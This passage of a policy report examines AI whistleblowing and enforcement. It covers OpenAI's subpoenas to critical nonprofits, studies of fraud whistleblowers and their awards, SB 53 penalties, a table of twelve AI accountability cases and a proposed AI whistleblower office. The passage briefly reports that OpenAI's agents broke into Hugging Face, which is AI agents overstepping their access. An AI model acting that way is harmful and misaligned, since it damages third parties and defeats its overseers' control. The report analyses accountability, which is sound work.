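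The sixty British parliamentarians who accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledge included prominent figures and made a clear complaint, but nobody had the power to enforce the pledge, and little happened afterward. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was easier to act on because the group named a law that OpenAI might have broken and that a state official could enforce.

A good public complaint can be short. One about xAI's coding model might fit on a page. It would quote xAI's promised limit on lying in the MASK test, with the date and an archived copy, and give the model's score and its source. It would include xAI's reply and note whether xAI's framework made any exception for coding models. It would end with a demand that xAI could meet or refuse, such as withdrawing the model until it met the limit.

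A group needs to take more care when its complaint relies on inside information. It should separate what it read in documents from what sources told it, and leave out details that only a few employees could have known. Publishing who funds the group also helps, because the company is likely to ask.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena records from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to The Verge's article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They included the Midas Project and Encode, a three-person group that had supported SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, says a sheriff's deputy served him at home one evening while the legislature was still debating the bill.

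Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He called a subpoena a routine step after Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding. He also said that the deputy was working for a standard delivery service, which had called Calvin in advance, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, similarly argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their donors.

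Calvin replied that Musk doesn't fund Encode and has never spoken to it. He believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that if OpenAI had asked only about funding from Musk, he would happily have told it he had none.

Kwon published the nine requests to Calvin, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, reproduces them in *OpenAI #15*. Most concern Musk, his companies or his bid to buy OpenAI, which supports Kwon's account. But OpenAI also asked for all of Encode's funding sources, all documents about OpenAI's own governance, and all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". As Kwon said, lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate, but it is hard to see what private messages about a transparency bill could have proved about Musk's donations. OpenAI's reason is even weaker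 in the case of the Midas Project. Johnston says the group had no part in the lawsuit, and Kwon answered that it had campaigned against the restructuring, as Musk had.

Some people inside OpenAI were uncomfortable too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He also thought that Musk did want to harm the company.

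OpenAI seems to have learned little from the demands. Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over his private communications, and he says the company never replied. Kwon said discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. The groups still had to deal with the demands. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Without that help, a small group might have stopped campaigning for a few months while the attorneys general were deciding whether to approve the restructuring.

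The subpoenas also created a risk for whistleblowers. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. California's shield law helps journalists protect their sources, but it may not cover a campaign group. An insider who talks to such a group should assume that the company's lawyers could someday ask for the messages, and the group should decide what to keep before a subpoena arrives, because destroying records afterwards can be illegal.

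## How well whistleblowing and outside enforcement work

A disclosure can succeed in four ways: the breach becomes known, the company corrects it, a court or regulator imposes a penalty, or companies behave better afterwards. One success doesn't guarantee the others. The public knows a great deal about how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards, but nobody has imposed a penalty. It is too early to know whether other developers now test their models more carefully.

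Better conduct by companies is the most valuable result of whistleblowing and outside enforcement, but it is also the hardest to measure, because a breach that a company decided against leaves no trace. No one appears to have measured it for AI companies. Most of the evidence concerns fraud in finance and health care, where whistleblower laws have operated for decades.

### Who uncovers fraud, and what happens to them

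In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought each one to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, journalists in 13%, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because an employee who secretly tipped off a reporter would not appear in the data.

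Whistleblowers often suffer for coming forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from published lists of notable cases, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, a range that allows for cases with unclear evidence. About half suffered damage to their careers, and four received death threats. Half first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside their organization.

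Other studies have found even more retaliation. Of the 17 employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample, more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This federal law lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of the cases they brought. More than a third said that the company had fired them, and only 6% said that it had opened an internal investigation.

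The lasting damage may be smaller than these figures suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' income was about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years later. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they would have missed a large pay cut if the person didn't move. Of the 89 whistleblowers they found on a professional networking site, 52% had moved to a job at least as good as their old one, but people whose careers had collapsed may have been less likely to keep a profile there.

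### The cases nobody records

None of these figures measures how likely an employee is to suffer retaliation. Beri and Baker sampled only well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, and Dey and colleagues sampled only people who had sued. Researchers never see cases that are resolved quickly inside the company, such as when an engineer reports a missing safeguard and the manager fixes it that afternoon.

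This can badly distort estimates of how often companies retaliate. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and their companies punish 100 of them. Half of the punished employees' cases become public, but only 5% of the other 900 do. Researchers who study the public cases would then find retaliation in 50 out of 95, or 53%, when the true rate was 10%.

Whistleblowing also looks more effective than it is because employees who stayed silent and reports that achieved nothing seldom make the news. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by collecting information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but they found too little to publish. Their finding that only 13% of whistleblowers sought anonymity has a similar weakness, since people who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

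Studies that compare similar groups under different rules are more reliable, because some of the bias affects both groups equally. Most research on financial awards uses this method.

### Awards and deterrence

Several US programmes pay whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and LawAI reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2012.

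Awards seem to bring more whistleblowers forward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The False Claims Act often applies in health care because the government pays many of the bills. The gap between industries remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was. Health care also had a lower share of frivolous suits than other industries, which is some evidence against critics' worry that awards encourage baseless accusations.

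Dey and colleagues tested awards more directly. After appeals courts in some parts of the United States made decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn, the courts affected by those decisions received 6.9% more False Claims Act lawsuits than otherwise expected. Government investigators spent longer on the new cases, and a slightly larger share ended in settlements, so the additional suits were apparently not frivolous. Employees were also no less likely to report internally first, although companies often fear that awards will discourage this.

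The evidence that protection from retaliation works is weaker. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led more employees to expose fraud. Their data ended only two years later, so they could easily have missed a slow effect. Their finding is still a reason for caution about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would compensate people after retaliation but pay no awards.

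Awards may also deter fraud. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examines four groups of whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. It compares spending on the treatments at issue with spending on similar care that the lawsuits did not affect. The suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements and saved an estimated $18.9 billion over five years, because providers billed for less of the suspect treatment.

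Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) has one reservation about Leder-Luis's method, which is that he drew some of his comparisons from different periods, giving him an extra choice that could influence the result. This probably doesn't overturn his conclusion, because the savings are so large. A bigger limitation is that he chose some of the largest successful cases, so an average lawsuit would save far less.

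Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, studied how the SEC's whistleblower awards affected companies that nobody had yet accused. They compared companies newly exposed to the threat of whistleblowing with companies that already faced a similar threat under state law because state pension funds owned their shares. They estimated that the probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, based on patterns in company accounts rather than proven frauds. They also found that state laws deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers more money.

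Companies took two to three years on average to respond to state whistleblower laws, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* On that timescale, SB 53, in force since January 2026, might not change companies' behaviour much until 2028, so it is too early to call the law a failure after eleven months.

### How far this carries over to AI

In a fraud case, the harm has usually already happened, and investigators can calculate how much money the company took. The whistleblower receives a share. An AI company that skips a safety test may not have harmed anyone yet. If an employee's warning leads the company to run the test and fix a dangerous flaw, no one can prove that the flaw would otherwise have caused a disaster, so no one can produce an estimate like Leder-Luis's for accidents that did not happen.

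Fraud is also illegal regardless of a company's policies, whereas an AI company may have written the rule it broke. Once a breach is exposed, the company can comply again by weakening the rule. A researcher who counted only breaches would then record an improvement, even though the company had become less careful. Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal, so there may be no penalty from which to pay a whistleblower award.

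AI companies move faster than the organisations in these studies. Beri and Baker found that continuing wrongdoing had typically lasted about three years in the cases where they could date its end. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. A three-year investigation of a model would end long after the company had replaced it.

Insiders are probably at least as important for exposing problems in AI as in finance. A public company has auditors, analysts and investors who study its accounts and may profit from finding a problem. Few outsiders have comparable access to a private AI developer's test records. But AI is a small field, and Beri and Baker expect that whistleblowers may lose friends as well as jobs.

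Many AI employees may speak out without being paid for it. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to have some moral motive, although a third also held a grudge. An award might therefore work mainly by making up for some of what people lose when they do what they already think is right, and AI researchers can lose a great deal.

### What an award under SB 53 would be worth

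SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers awards. If California copied the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower whose report led to one maximum penalty of $1 million would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. The hypothetical researcher with $3.2 million in shares would lose at least $962,500 if fired, even if a new employer replaced half of the unvested shares. The largest award, $300,000, would cover less than a third of that loss.

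The researcher might get nothing. The SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a single SB 53 violation would never qualify under the same rule. The state might decline to act, or it might lose. If the researcher saw a 20% chance of a maximum penalty, the 30% award would be worth $60,000 on average. That would cover the financial risk only if the chance of being identified and fired was below about 6%.

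A bigger share would not solve the problem, because even the whole $1 million would barely exceed the researcher's smallest loss. Beri and Baker also explain that an award should stay below the penalty. If it were higher, an employee and a company could arrange a violation together, collect the award and split what was left after paying the penalty.

Larger penalties would help much more, as these examples at the maximum show.

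| Penalty | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation ($1 million) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Four SB 53 violations ($4 million) | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| 80 SB 53 violations ($80 million) | $8 million | $24 million |
| 3% of a developer's $20 billion turnover ($600 million) | $60 million | $180 million |

Dey and colleagues put the expected award under the False Claims Act at about $140,000. A whistleblower who loses $6,500 a year would lose $65,000 over ten years, less than half that amount. The award would offset much less of the loss for someone with millions of dollars in shares at stake.

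Very large awards may tempt employees to delay reporting if each additional violation increases the payment. Delay is especially dangerous if the violation is an unmonitored test of a model that can hack. A programme could reduce the temptation by paying a larger share to people who report early.

### What changed in the AI cases

A company may change something after an exposure for other reasons, so the change alone doesn't show that the exposure worked. In April 2025 the news site Obsolete asked OpenAI about the quiet departure of its head of preparedness. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework shortly afterwards, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But OpenAI had already been working on the revision, so the question may have had no effect on it.

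In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to rating each new model from one to three in four areas of risk, including loss of control. The group claims that no such ratings appeared for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra (Capital, 2026, *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*).

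OpenAI responded that it complies with the law and publishes its results in system cards. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate category for loss of control. This complaint is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it concerns the document that OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53. But OpenAI may have assigned the ratings privately, which would weaken the complaint because the dispute would then be about whether it had to publish them.

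| Case | Who exposed it | What changed | How long it took | Did the exposure cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | A former employee, then leaked documents | OpenAI apologised, dropped the clauses and began releasing former staff | One day for the apology | Almost certainly |
| Computing power for superalignment (2024) | A departing team leader, then a magazine | No known correction; OpenAI closed the team | – | No correction to explain |
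| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card (2025) | Outside observers | Google published a card | About three weeks after release | Unclear; Google may have planned to |
| OpenAI's restructuring (2025) | Former staff, campaigners and attorneys general | The nonprofit kept control, and a safety committee can halt releases | Six months from open letter to final terms | The attorneys general very probably did; the letter may have helped |
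| Meta's chatbot rules (2025) | A leaked document | Meta removed the examples involving children | Before the story appeared | Almost certainly |
| xAI's limit on lying (2025) | Outsiders who compared a score with the promise | A later model scored just inside the limit | By a later release | Doubtful; it was a different model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards (2026) | The Midas Project | No known correction | Ten months without a public result | No correction to explain |
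| OpenAI's founding mission (2026) | Musk, through a lawsuit | The court ordered nothing | Under two years to a verdict | No correction to explain |
| Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI (2026) | Two employees, internally | No new protocols in response, according to the employees | – | No correction to explain |
| Hugging Face break-in (2026) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Stronger safeguards and a state lawsuit | 118 days from OpenAI's disclosure to the lawsuit | Very probably, though the break-in itself also gave OpenAI a reason to act |
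| Missing risk ratings (2026) | The Midas Project | No known correction | Nearly three months so far | No correction to explain |
| Dismissal of three safety researchers (2026) | The researchers | OpenAI repeated its support for outside evaluation and began a limited programme | Just over a month | Doubtful; Altman had promised wider access before the dismissals |

In the two clearest successes, a reporter had a document that the company could not plausibly disown, and the company could easily fix the problem by deleting some text. OpenAI could drop its exit terms without slowing down a model, and Meta could remove a few examples from its rules without retraining one. Giving OpenAI's superalignment team its promised computing power would have cost far more than either change.

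Exposure has led to corrections more often than penalties. Of the twelve cases, five led to no known correction and none has yet led to a fine. Critics want Bonta to revisit even the restructuring deal, which is the largest concession any authority has obtained.

The Hugging Face break-in drew by far the most extensive response. KJZZ reports that OpenAI changed its safeguards and reviewed its agents' activity for other incidents. Bonta's lawsuit came quickly for a lawsuit of its kind, but it followed a break-in that employees' warnings might have prevented. So far, the authorities have acted more readily after an incident than on evidence that one was likely.

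An exposure can also make later ones less likely. Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, warned OpenAI's remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denies firing them for these reasons. If employees believe her anyway, some future breaches will go unreported and be missing from tables like this one.

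Like the research on other industries, these twelve cases are biased because they leave out problems that staff quietly resolved and breaches that nobody reported. They are also too few to give a reliable success rate, and most involve one company.

### A whistleblower office for AI

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate reports about the whole AI industry. People could report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and receive a share of any penalty. The office would advise people who weren't sure whether they had seen a violation, and the law would forbid retaliation against them. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggests a simpler option to California's policy advisers, a dedicated government hotline or office, and argues that companies would benefit too because officials would handle their trade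 secrets securely.

The advice service might be the most useful part. An engineer's legal protection can depend on whether a promise appears in a company's SB 53 framework or in another document, and few engineers will know the difference. An adviser could tell them before they sent anything. The office might also help people who doubt that reporting is worthwhile. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubts about whether anyone would act on their report.

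The number of reports should be manageable. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints in 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small to sort through them. AI has far fewer insiders. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that the 1,386 signers of a petition to slow AI development, including her, made up 8% to 10% of frontier laboratory staff, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If one in a hundred sent a report each year, the office would receive 140 to 170 from staff, few enough for a small team to read closely. Members of the public would add more.

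Finding staff who can judge the reports would be harder, because they would need to understand how companies train and test frontier models, and those companies can pay them far more than a government can. The office would also need good cybersecurity, which Beri and Baker recommend to protect whistleblowers' identities.

The most serious objection is that the office, like the attorney general, couldn't enforce a rule that doesn't exist. It would need the power to demand records and a mandate to investigate serious dangers as well as violations. Without both, it could disappoint people who took risks to come forward and discourage others from contacting it.

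California could start with a specialist unit inside the attorney general's office, which already receives protected reports under SB 53 and can sue. That would be quicker than creating a new agency, and AI company staff wouldn't have to choose between two state offices. The European AI Office's reporting channel is a working model for the intake system. A federal office could cover developers in every state but would be of limited use until Congress passed safety duties for it to enforce.

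Awards for whistleblowers can come later, because under SB 53's current penalties they would cost little but persuade few well-paid researchers. Beri and Baker also warn that companies could cite a generous programme as a reason to resist audits. Secure reporting, good advice and immigration help for people whose visas depend on their employer would be useful immediately, whatever the size of the penalties. The United States grants S visas to some people who assist investigators. Beri and Baker suggest them mainly for informants abroad, but a similar arrangement could protect a researcher in San Francisco.

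The office should publish how many reports it receives, how many it investigates, how long it takes to handle them, and what happens to the people who sent them. It should include reports that produced no result, because almost all the existing research leaves them out.
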